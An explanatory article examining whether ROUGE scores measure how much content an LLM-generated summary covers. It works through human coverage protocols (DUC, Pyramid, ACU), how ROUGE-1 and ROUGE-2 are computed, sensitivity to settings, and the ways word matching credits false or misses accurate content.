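# Does ROUGE measure how much content an LLM-written summary covers?

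## What content coverage is and how people measure it

Automatic summarization means using a computer to shorten a text while keeping the important information. Early systems picked out whole sentences from the text, while large language models (LLMs) write new ones. To compare systems, researchers use scores, and the best-known automatic ones are the ROUGE family, which counts the words and short word sequences that a system's summary shares with a human-written one. People often read a ROUGE score as the share of content that the summary covers. Whether they are right depends on what "content coverage" means and on what people find when they measure it by hand.

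The source is the document or documents that a summary condenses. The reference is a summary, usually written by a person, that serves as the standard of comparison, and the candidate is the summary being scored. An extractive candidate copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one rewords the content. According to *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), researchers treated summarization as sentence selection for decades, so they could score a system by checking whether it chose the same sentences as a person. But when people write a summary freely, they use their own words, and LLMs mostly do too. The candidate and reference may then share no sentences, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded passages carry the same information.

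### Covering the reference and covering the source

As an example, an invented news story reports that a pump failed on Monday at the Eastfield water plant and the plant shut down. The shutdown has left 12,000 homes without water, the town is handing out bottled water at the school, and repairs should finish by Thursday. Near the end, the story mentions that the plant opened in 1962 and that its manager, Ana Reyes, retires this year.

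Suppose a hurried writer produced this reference: "The Eastfield water plant, which opened in 1962, has shut. Its manager, Ana Reyes, retires this year." A candidate that makes the same points in other words has perfect reference coverage, which is the share of the reference's information that the candidate also states. But its source coverage, which is how well it states the important information in the source, is very poor, because a resident would not learn why the taps are dry or where to get water. A candidate about the 12,000 homes, the bottled water and the Thursday repair would have good source coverage but almost no reference coverage.

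People sometimes confuse covering the source document with covering a reference summary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a series of public evaluations of summarization systems, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), starting in 2001. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over) describes coverage there as how well candidates "cover the content of the documents (as expressed by the model summary)", where the model summary is the reference. This measures coverage of the source by comparing the candidate with the reference, which works only if the reference includes the right content. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly and adds that the references in common datasets may not always be trustworthy.

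Neither kind of coverage measures accuracy. A candidate that stated everything in the reference and then falsely added that saboteurs broke the pump would still have 100 percent reference coverage. For its evaluation, NIST (2002) therefore asked for separate judgments of writing quality, coverage, and the relevance of material that appeared only in the candidate.

Fluency can come apart from content too, as the scores in Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2006*, show. One entry was a crude baseline that simply returned the opening sentences of the most recent article on the topic. Since a journalist had written those sentences, it beat all 34 competing systems on focus, on coherence and on the clarity of its references to people and things. On content it came second from last. Overall preference mixes the two. NIST's assessors gave one system's summary about global warming the top mark of 5 for overall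 quality and a 3, "barely acceptable", for content. (Content here meant information that helped to answer the topic question, with no reference involved, so it was closer to source coverage.)

### DUC coverage scores

Until 2004, human judges at DUC measured reference coverage by comparing each candidate summary with a reference summary. Someone read the source and wrote the reference, which software then split into short units, roughly clauses. For each unit, a judge marked every sentence in the candidate that expressed any part of it, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences conveyed together. In 2001 the options were all, most, some, hardly any and none; from 2002 they were percentages in steps of 20. The candidate's score was the average over the units. For example, if a reference has four units and the judge enters 100, 60, 20 and 0 percent, coverage is 45 percent.

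The difficult step is estimating how much of a reference unit the candidate covers. Lin and Hovy's *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* discusses an example from the 2001 data in which the reference gave an earthquake's death toll as 3,000 and perhaps 5,000, while the candidate said that thousands were feared dead. A judge has to decide whether the candidate covers all of that unit, most of it, or some. Judges did not always score such cases consistently. Because many systems extracted the same sentences, judges often compared the same sentence with the same reference unit more than once, and Lin and Hovy found conflicting scores for these repeats in 18 percent of the 5,921 single-document judgments.

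The choice of reference also mattered. Harman and Over had one person judge the same 50-word candidates against two different references, and a candidate's two scores differed on average by 48 percent of the higher one. Scores combined over many sources were steadier. The systems' median scores correlated at 0.64 between the two sets of references, and at 0.72 to 0.84 between different judges using the same references. DUC coverage scores are therefore of some use for evaluating a system, but of little use for evaluating a single summary.

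NIST dropped the procedure after 2004 because, as Dang explains, researchers wanted a measure that did not depend on a single reference. By then, Lin had already used the procedure's DUC coverage scores as the human standard for testing the ROUGE scores he introduced in *ROUGE* (2004).

### The Pyramid method

Also in 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed treating disagreement between summary writers as information. Several people each write a reference summary of the same source. Annotators identify content units, which are pieces of information no bigger than a clause, and weight each unit by the number of references that contain it. In their example, about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, all four references include the fact that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three include 1991 as the date of the indictment,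 so the date has weight 3. The method is called the pyramid method because few units reach the top weight and many appear in only one reference.

A candidate's score is the total weight of its content units divided by the largest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best candidate with four units contains both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A candidate with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 totals 11 and scores 11/14, or 0.79. Six different sets of four units reach the maximum of 14, and the method gives all six full marks, which no comparison with a single reference can do.

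This first version of the score resembles precision because it measures how good the candidate's units are. Nenkova and colleagues later added a version closer to recall. It divides the candidate's total by the highest total possible for a summary with as many units as the average reference, so a candidate with too few units scores lower. In DUC 2005, the recall version separated systems better and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

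The weights bring the measurement closer to source coverage, because agreement among several writers is some evidence of what matters in the source, but this requires a fair number of writers. Using ten summaries for each of three document sets, Nenkova and colleagues compared the results from small pyramids with those from a pyramid built from nine references. They checked how often the results differed on which of two summaries was better, or whether the two were about equal. The results differed 35 percent of the time with one reference and 10 percent with five. With four or more references, no clearly better summary scored below a worse one. Most datasets in use today supply one reference per source.

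### Atomic Content Units

With only one reference, there are no weights to compute, so the units form a simple checklist. Liu and colleagues built their protocol on this idea. An Atomic Content Unit (ACU) is a single fact from the reference plus the minimum context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote the units themselves, starting with the main clause of each reference sentence and then adding its other facts one at a time. Crowd workers then judged, yes or no, whether a candidate summary states each fact. The score is the fraction of units matched.

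A better reference summary for the Eastfield story is "A pump failure shut the Eastfield water plant on Monday, leaving 12,000 homes without water. Repairs should finish by Thursday." The candidate summary is "Thousands of Eastfield homes lost their water when a broken pump forced the local plant to close. The town is handing out bottled water at the school."

| Unit from the reference | Does the candidate state it? |
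|---|---|
| The Eastfield water plant shut. | Yes |
| The plant shut on Monday. | No |
| A pump failure caused the shutdown. | Yes |
| The shutdown left 12,000 homes without water. | No |
| Repairs should finish by Thursday. | No |

Two of the five units match, so the ACU score is 0.4. The bottled water doesn't add to the score, however useful it is to residents, because the reference doesn't mention it. The fourth unit is a close call because the candidate says that homes lost water but gives "thousands" where the reference gives a number. A lenient annotator would count it as a match, which would raise the score to 0.6.

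In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) object to this lack of partial credit. They broke references down further, into questions and answers about each verb, and in 21 percent of cases a candidate contained some but not all of the answers for a verb. They also object that nobody has defined how small an "atomic" fact is, which Liu and colleagues concede. This second problem seems to me less serious for comparing systems than it sounds, because all candidate summaries of a source are scored against the same list of units.

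 Liu and colleagues make the same argument in their own defence.

An ACU score is a form of recall: it counts what the candidate includes and ignores what else is there. As Zhang and colleagues point out about their own closely related score, a candidate that copied out the whole source would get full marks. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a normalized score, which multiplies the ACU score by

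$$e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)}$$

where $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of candidate and reference in words and $\alpha$ sets how harsh the penalty is. A candidate no longer than the reference keeps its full score. With $\alpha = 2$, the setting for their main news dataset, a candidate twice as long as the reference keeps about 61 percent of it.

This work produced the RoSE benchmark, which contains about 22,000 summary-level annotations of the output of 28 systems on three datasets, two of news articles and one of chat dialogues. Agreement between annotators was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd workers in SummEval, an older and widely used collection of ratings, reached 0.49.

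### What evidence of validity would look like

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a concept of validity from educational testing, in which validity applies to the interpretation of a score, not to the score itself. ROUGE measures shared words, so interpreting a higher score as more content covered needs support.

One kind of support is evidence that the score depends on content and little else. Deleting the 12,000 homes from a summary of the Eastfield story should lower the score, but changing "shut" to "closed", or reordering the sentences without changing what they say, should not affect it. The other kind is agreement with human judgments of coverage on the type of summary being scored. Most of the systems in DUC 2001 produced extracts, according to Lin and Hovy, and a score that tracks coverage among extracts, which reuse the source's wording, may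 not track it among abstractive summaries from an LLM.

The human judgments also have to be about coverage. In SummEval, experts rated summaries separately for coherence and for relevance, which is the closest to source coverage. Xiao and colleagues found that the same expert's ratings of these two qualities correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as different experts' ratings of the same quality (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may have been rating much the same thing both times, so a metric that agrees with their relevance ratings could be measuring coherence.

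Random error in the human scores also limits how closely a metric can agree with them. The correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not random error. If human scores have a reliability of 0.64, even a metric with no random error cannot be expected to correlate with them above 0.8.

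### Correlation, by system and by summary

Researchers usually report agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's coefficient depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of items that both measures rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small correction).

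Either coefficient can apply to whole systems or to single summaries, and the results can differ a lot. In this invented example, three systems each summarize two sources, and every summary has a human coverage score and a metric score.

| System | Source 1: human | Source 1: metric | Source 2: human | Source 2: metric | Average: human | Average: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
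| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

System-level correlation compares the two columns of averages. Both rank C first, B second and A third, so Kendall's coefficient is 1, and Pearson's is 0.98. Summary-level correlation, as Liu and colleagues define it, compares the candidates for one source at a time and then averages over sources. The metric wrongly places A above B on source 1 and B above C on source 2. On each source, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so Kendall's coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Pearson's coefficient averages 0.58. The summary-level coefficients are lower because the mistakes on individual sources cancel out in the system averages.

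So a high system-level correlation supports using a metric to decide which of several systems covers more content, but it does not justify treating a single summary's score as a measure of its coverage. Lin tested ROUGE only on system averages.

System-level figures also rest on few data points. Eight systems, the number RoSE has for two of its datasets, make 28 pairs, and reversing one pair moves Kendall's coefficient by 0.07. The way scores are grouped also affects which metric looks best. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ranked 32 metrics by twelve correlation measures, and on SummEval no two measures produced the same ranking. The names for the groupings vary too. Gao and colleagues call the source-by-source calculation "input-level", while *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls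 it "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over the pooled summaries of all sources.

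## How ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are calculated

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. The simplest measures in Lin's package are ROUGE-1, which is based on single words, and ROUGE-2, which is based on word pairs. Neither uses the meanings of the words.

### From text to matches

The software first splits both texts into words, usually after putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation. By default, *ROUGE Score* in TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation tools, replaces every character that isn't a letter or digit with a space. This does little harm in ordinary prose, but it splits "12,000" into "12" and "000". If a candidate wrongly gave the number of Eastfield homes without water as 15,000, it would still match the reference on "000" and on the word pair "000 homes".

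An optional next step, stemming, strips word endings so that different forms of a word can match. Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal" and the candidate is "the court rejects all appeals". Without stemming, the candidate matches two of the reference's five words ("the" and "court"). With stemming, it matches four, because "rejects" and "rejected" both become "reject" and "appeals" becomes "appeal".

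The other option removes common words, called stop words, such as "the" and "of". They appear in almost any English text, so a match on them is poor evidence of shared content. But the original package's list also included numbers and the names of days and months among its roughly 600 entries, according to Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a rewrite of the package. Using that list would delete "Monday" and "Thursday", which two of the five facts in the Eastfield checklist depend on. Google's version doesn't offer stop-word removal, partly because the list has no clear licence.

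The software then counts the n-grams in each text. If an n-gram appears in both, the number of matches is the smaller of its two counts. Without this cap, a candidate could score well by repeating itself: "the the the the the" would match "the court rejected the appeal" five times. With the cap it gets two matches, because the reference contains "the" twice. In symbols, the number of matches is

$$M_n=\sum_{g}\min\big(c_C(g),\,c_R(g)\big)$$

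where $g$ runs over all n-grams of length $n$, and $c_C(g)$ and $c_R(g)$ are the numbers of times that $g$ appears in the candidate and in the reference.

The last step is to divide:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{M_n}{\sum_g c_R(g)}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{M_n}{\sum_g c_C(g)}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The denominator is the number of n-grams in the reference for recall and in the candidate for precision. A text of five words has five unigrams and four bigrams.

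### The court example

The next example again uses "the court rejected the appeal" as the reference, with two new candidates. Candidate A is "judges turned down the challenge" and candidate B is "the court granted the appeal". The reference's word pairs are "the court", "court rejected", "rejected the" and "the appeal".

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | the (once) | the (twice), court, appeal |
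| ROUGE-1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Word pairs in the candidate | judges turned, turned down, down the, the challenge | the court, court granted, granted the, the appeal |
| Pairs shared with the reference | none | the court, the appeal |
| ROUGE-2 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

All three sentences have five words, so recall, precision and F1 are the same here.

Only A has the same meaning as the reference. B reports the opposite outcome, yet it scores four times as high on ROUGE-1. The only word A shares with the reference is "the". *PAGE* (2025), a paper on text generation, describes ROUGE-1 as a basic measure of content coverage, which is a common way to read it. That reading ranks these two candidates in the wrong order. I chose the sentences to make the problem obvious, and longer summaries of the same story will usually share at least some names and places.

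The optional steps don't raise A's scores. Stemming makes no difference, since no two words here are forms of the same word. Removing "the" leaves three words in the reference ("court rejected appeal"), so on ROUGE-1 A drops to 0 and B drops to 2/3, or 0.67. On ROUGE-2, B drops from 0.5 to 0 because both of its matching pairs contained "the".

### Recall, precision or F1

Lin's 2004 paper defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall only, which was enough for DUC because DUC limited the length of summaries. As Lin (2005) explains in *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, a later version added precision and an F-measure for evaluations without an enforced length limit. Users can weight the F-measure towards recall or precision, and the default weights them equally, which makes it F1. Of the three measures, recall is the closest in form to reference coverage, because it divides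 by the size of the reference.

Most papers now report F1. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that this choice had no empirical motivation, and that DUC itself used recall from 2005 onwards.

F1 depends on precision as well as recall, so it doesn't measure the share of the reference that a summary covers, even when every match is genuine. The candidate "the court rejected the appeal on Monday after a short hearing" contains the whole reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1. But only five of its eleven words match, so its precision is 0.45 and its F1 is 0.63. Reading that F1 as coverage would wrongly suggest that more than a third of the reference was missing.

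### What bigrams add

Word order does not affect ROUGE-1. The scrambled "appeal the the rejected court" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score against the court reference because it uses the same five words. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

Bigrams capture only the order of adjacent words, though. "The appeal rejected the court" is nonsense, but it has three of the reference's four word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.75. ROUGE-2 also penalizes changes of wording more than ROUGE-1 does, because replacing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks two pairs. Candidate B differs from the reference by one word, so it matches four of the five unigrams but only two of the four bigrams.

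ROUGE-2 scores therefore run much lower than ROUGE-1 scores. In *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, Hong, Conroy and colleagues (2014) collected summaries from 12 extractive systems for the DUC 2004 news task, in which a system condenses about ten articles into 100 words. They scored all the summaries with the same ROUGE settings. One system, ICSISumm, had a recall of 38.4 percent on single words, 9.8 percent on pairs and 1.7 percent on runs of four words. These figures come from the same summaries and references, so they can't all be the share of content covered, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over the others. At most, summaries that score higher on one of these measures could also cover more content.

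The choice between ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 can also change how systems rank. In the same comparison, a simple baseline called Greedy-KL scored higher than the best official entry from 2004 on ROUGE-1 (38.0 versus 37.6 percent) but lower on ROUGE-2 (8.5 versus 9.0 percent).

Papers often also report ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5. ROUGE-2 gives both the same score because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference.

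### Several references

Some datasets have more than one reference per source, and Lin's 2004 paper gives two different ways to combine them. One pools the references, adding up the matches with each reference and dividing by the total number of n-grams in all of them:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_{R}\sum_{g}\min\big(c_C(g),\,c_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{R}\sum_{g}c_R(g)}$$

A word that appears in several references counts several times, so a candidate summary gains more from words that the reference writers agree on. Lin considers this a merit. The pyramid method similarly gives more weight to content that several writers include, but it measures agreement on facts rather than words.

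A page later, the paper gives the other rule, which scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}_{\text{multi}}=\max_i\ \text{ROUGE-N}(R_i,\,C)$$

Under this rule, a candidate scores well if it resembles any one writer's summary, and agreement among the writers no longer matters. Both formulas still appear in the literature, and the survey *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) gives one after the other.

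Suppose a second writer had summarized the ruling as "judges turned down the appeal". The scores for the two candidates are then as follows.

| Scored against | A, ROUGE-1 | B, ROUGE-1 | A, ROUGE-2 | B, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the court rejected the appeal" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "judges turned down the appeal" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both, pooled | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
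| Both, highest score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The second reference helps A a lot because its writer happened to choose similar words. On ROUGE-1, B still leads with pooling and ties with A under the maximum. On ROUGE-2, the two tie with pooling, and A wins under the maximum. The rule for combining references therefore determines whether the accurate candidate beats the false one. A plain average of the two scores gives the same result as pooling here because the references are equally long. If one were longer, pooling would give it more weight.

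Lin wanted to compare systems with people, but the only human summaries available were usually the references themselves. A human summary taken from a set of four references can be scored against only the other three, while a system's summary could be scored against all four and would have one more chance of a good match. Lin therefore left out each reference in turn, took the highest score among the rest, and averaged the results, a procedure known as jackknifing. With two references, each maximum is taken over a single score, so the result is the average of the two scores.

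Software packages also differ in how they combine scores from multiple references. According to Lin's notes, the 2005 version of ROUGE can either average the scores over the references or use the best match. The average is the default, and Lin recommends it for summaries because several different summaries of a source can be equally good. He recommends the best match for machine translation, where agreeing with one reference translation is enough. TorchMetrics uses the best match by default, so the two packages' default scores for the same summaries will differ whenever a source has more than one reference.

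### How much the settings matter

Hong and colleagues found three papers that reported different ROUGE-1 recall for the same system, the best official entry in DUC 2004: 39.1, 38.3 and 30.8 percent. The papers used different ROUGE settings. Besides stemming and stop words, the settings include where to cut off a summary that is too long. Some researchers kept the first 100 words and others the first 665 bytes. The highest and lowest scores for this one system differ by 8.3 points, whereas the best and worst of the 12 systems that Hong and colleagues scored with identical settings differed by only 4.5 points.

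A single default setting can noticeably change ROUGE scores. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing text about cited papers, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because one package stems words by default and the other doesn't. If a new model and an old one were scored with different packages, a 3-point lead for the new model might therefore be due entirely to the change of package.

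If settings only moved every system's score up or down together, researchers could fix the problem by agreeing on any one configuration. But settings also affect how well the scores agree with people. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested every combination of five choices:

- eight ways of counting matches, including ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L
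- stemming or no stemming
- stop words kept or removed
- recall, precision or F-measure
- the mean or the median of a system's scores on individual summaries

Together, these give 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 variants. Graham compared each variant's scores for the DUC 2004 systems with human scores, and the Pearson correlations ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. The best variant was mean ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and with stop words removed. The worst used runs of four words.

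The correlation for ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.459 to 0.720, depending on the variant. With no stemming, stop words kept and scores averaged by the mean, ROUGE-1 precision had a correlation of 0.720 and ROUGE-1 recall 0.470. Removing stop words raised recall's correlation to 0.604. ROUGE-2 was less sensitive to these settings, and all 24 of its variants had correlations between 0.672 and 0.786.

These figures are correlations with Graham's combined human score, which averaged a summary's DUC coverage score and its ratings for linguistic quality, such as whether it was grammatical and easy to follow. With coverage scores alone, the correlation for ROUGE-2 recall, without stemming or stop words, rose from 0.742 to 0.912, above the overall winner's 0.878.

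Graham treats the earlier preference for recall as a likely bias, because DUC coverage scores are themselves a form of recall and so favour metrics built the same way. I think that is a fair complaint about a measure of overall quality. For measuring reference coverage, however, the similarity is a reason to choose recall, and Graham's "best" variant is best for measuring overall quality instead.

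The choice of variant also changed conclusions about systems. Graham rescored the 12 systems from Hong and colleagues with her best variant instead of ROUGE-2 recall with stop words kept. The fourth-place system moved to first, and the second-place system, OCCAMS_V, fell to seventh. Some changes in rank were likely, since Hong and colleagues had found no significant differences among their top six systems on ROUGE-2. But with Graham's variant, nine of the 12 systems, including OCCAMS_V, scored significantly lower than at least one other system.

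### Missing settings and faulty software

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely omitted settings needed to reproduce the scores. Many had also used unofficial packages with bugs that produce wrong scores. Grusky concluded that readers can hardly ever tell which scores are correct, because few papers name their software.

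*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) later surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found a similar lack of detail about settings. Of the papers that used ROUGE, 62.6 percent gave no details of the implementation. For about 77 percent of the metrics in the survey, the paper gave no reason for choosing the metric, and for another 10 percent the reason was that earlier work had used it.

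These gaps affect a large part of the field. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69 percent used no other metric. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate the automatic evaluation of summaries. Two annotators also read a sample of 50 papers and found a statement of what the metric was supposed to measure for only 21 to 36 percent of the metrics mentioned. Readers who see a ROUGE score will often have to guess whether the researchers meant it to measure coverage or quality in general.

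A paper can report its ROUGE settings in one line, as Hong and colleagues did by printing the version number and all the options they gave to Lin's program. Readers can see from that line that the program stemmed the words, kept the stop words, cut each summary at 100 words and averaged the scores over the references.

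## What word matching wrongly credits and what it misses

Word matching can score a summary too high when it shares words with the reference but not information, and too low when it states the same information in other words. These errors can offset each other, so a score may be about right even though word matching misjudged parts of the content.

This happens with the Eastfield summaries. The candidate states two of the five facts in the reference, so its ACU score is 0.4. Its ROUGE-1 recall is close to that only by luck, at 8/21, or 0.38, counting "12,000" as two words. The eight matches are "a", "the", "pump", "Eastfield", "plant", "homes" and two instances of "water". "A" and "the" are stop words. "Homes" belongs to a fact that the annotator marked as missing, and at least one "water" comes from the bottled water, which isn't in the reference. "Shut" doesn't match "close" and "failure"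 doesn't match "broken", although both summaries report that the pump failed and the plant shut.

### Role reversal, negation and wrong numbers

Lin's example sentences about police and a gunman show that the same words can describe opposite events. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The table includes Lin's candidates and two more, all scored with stemming so that "kill" matches "killed".

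| Candidate | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| the gunman kill police | No | 1 | 0.33 |
| the gunman was killed by police | Yes | 1 | 0.33 |
| officers shot dead an armed man | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Three of the candidates contain all four words of the reference, so they score 1 on ROUGE-1, even though one of them has the gunman killing the police. ROUGE-2 lowers that false sentence's score to 1/3, but it gives the accurate passive sentence the same score, because "the gunman" is the only word pair that either sentence shares with the reference. Switching to F1 puts the false sentence ahead on ROUGE-1, because the passive sentence's two extra words lower its score to 0.8 while the false sentence still scores 1.

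Lin's package has other measures that take account of word order, but they don't distinguish the two sentences here. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared sequence, gives both a recall of 2/4. ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words in the same order with any gap between them, gives both 1/6. English can put the victim before or after the verb, so word order alone doesn't show who killed whom.

ROUGE-2 is good at detecting scrambled text. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026) tested this in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*. They took machine summaries of company reports, swapped neighbouring words at regular intervals, and checked whether each metric scored the original strictly higher. ROUGE-1 never did, because it counts single words and a swap leaves those counts unchanged. ROUGE-2 always did. A reader can usually still recover the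 facts from a sentence with two neighbouring words swapped, so the lower score mostly reflects lost fluency rather than lost content.

In another of their tests, a language model replaced some of the words in a summary with its own guesses. ROUGE-1 was higher for the original summary 98 percent of the time. A harmless synonym lowers ROUGE-1 as much as an error does, so this result would be impressive only if every guess had changed the meaning.

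Machine summaries also contain mistakes about who did what. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generated summary of *The Lord of the Rings* that says Sauron is pursuing Gandalf, when he is pursuing Frodo, who has the ring. If this 22-word summary were scored against a copy with that name corrected, it would get 21/22, or 0.95, on ROUGE-1.

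Adding a negation can lower the score even less. If the reference is "repairs will finish by Thursday" and the candidate is "repairs will not finish by Thursday", ROUGE-1 recall is 1, because all five reference words are there. Inserting "not" can lower ROUGE-1 recall only if it pushes other words past a length limit. ROUGE-1 F1 falls only to 0.91 and ROUGE-2 recall to 0.75. An accurate rewording such as "the town expects the fix before Friday" scores 0 on all three measures.

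A wrong number lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does. If a candidate copies the whole Eastfield reference but changes 12,000 homes to 15,000, it loses one of 21 matches on ROUGE-1 and two of 20 on ROUGE-2. A candidate that keeps the correct number but writes "closed" instead of "shut" loses the same number of matches. Both score 0.95 on ROUGE-1 and 0.90 on ROUGE-2, although only the first misinforms the reader.

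The effect of negation also depends on the language. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, altered texts in six Indian languages with changes such as negating verbs, changing numbers and swapping names. Negation lowered ROUGE markedly in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati. A likely reason is that Tamil and Telugu often build the negative into the verb, which produces a different word, while the other four usually add a separate word and leave the verb unchanged. If so, the scores differ because of how each language writes negation, since the change in meaning is the same in all six.

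### Which words produce the score

Invented sentences can show only that false matches are possible. In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2021) measured how common they are when ROUGE-1 is used on real summaries.

Deutsch and Roth used data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the NIST evaluation series that followed DUC. The 2008 data has 48 sets of about ten news articles, with four human references for each set and candidate summaries from 58 systems. Annotators had already applied the pyramid method, labeling every phrase in the references and candidates that expressed a given content unit. Phrases with the same label state the same information, and Deutsch and Roth assume that phrases without a shared label state different information.

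ROUGE-1 can be seen as a list of word pairings, with each matched word in the candidate linked to one word in the reference. Call this list $A$ and its total weight $W(A)$, which for ROUGE-1 is just the number of matches. Let $A_{\text{SCU}}$ be the pairings in which both words belong to phrases with the same content-unit label. The share of the score that comes from shared information is then

$$\text{Prop}_{\text{SCU}}=\frac{W(A_{\text{SCU}})}{W(A)}$$

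In one of their examples, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal in a close match on Friday" and the candidate is "Federer beat Djokovic and will play Nadal on Friday". Five words match, but only two of those matches link phrases with the same information, so the proportion is 2/5. For the reversed gunman sentence, the proportion would be 0/4, even though its ROUGE-1 score is perfect.

On TAC 2008, the average was 25 percent. For about half of the summaries it was below 25 percent, and only 4 percent of summaries reached 50 percent or more. These figures are also generous to ROUGE. When a word appears several times, there is more than one way to pair its occurrences, and Deutsch and Roth chose the pairing with the most shared information. (They ran the same analysis on BERTScore, which matches words by their vectors, and found a lower share.)

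A second analysis used software to label the matches by grammatical type. It covered the TAC summaries and summaries that two neural systems wrote for CNN/DailyMail, a widely used dataset of news articles.

| Type of match | Share of ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | Share of ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Stop words | 54.6% | 48.4% |
| A verb together with its subject, its object or both | 2.2% | 6.7% |
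| A verb together with both subject and object | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a match can have several types. For instance, "the" in "the trampoline" counts as both a stop word and a topic word, because topic words include whole noun phrases as well as single nouns, verbs, adjectives, names and numerals. Numerals made up only 1.5 percent of the score on TAC 2008, so a system could get most of its figures wrong and barely lower its score. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020), has the same table, although its text gives the topic share as 70.1 percent.

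The 2.2 percent figure comes from a very strict test, in which Deutsch and Roth treat only the verb combinations as matches that carry information. In one of their examples, "Gavin bounced on the trampoline" and "Gavin was jumping on the trampoline" describe much the same event, yet none of the four matching words counts as information because "bounced" and "jumping" don't match. They also acknowledge that the combinations miss facts in phrases such as "the Turkish journalist", which gives a nationality without a verb. The 25 percent figure is better evidence because it relies on people's judgments of meaning.

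### Topic words as a stand-in for facts

Deutsch and Roth conclude that ROUGE largely measures whether two summaries discuss the same topics. This is a strong objection to reading a score of 0.4 as "40 percent of the content", but a weaker one to using ROUGE to rank candidate summaries. A ranking depends on the differences between scores, and shared topics may not explain those differences even if they account for most of each score.

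Suppose a reference has 100 words, and two candidate summaries each match 30 of them through stop words and general topic words. One candidate matches 5 more words by stating facts from the reference, and the other matches 15 more. Their recall scores are 0.35 and 0.45. Most of each score comes from matches unrelated to shared facts, but the scores still rank the candidates correctly. Even if stating the facts added no matches, the ranking could still be right if systems that found the right topics also tended to find the right facts.

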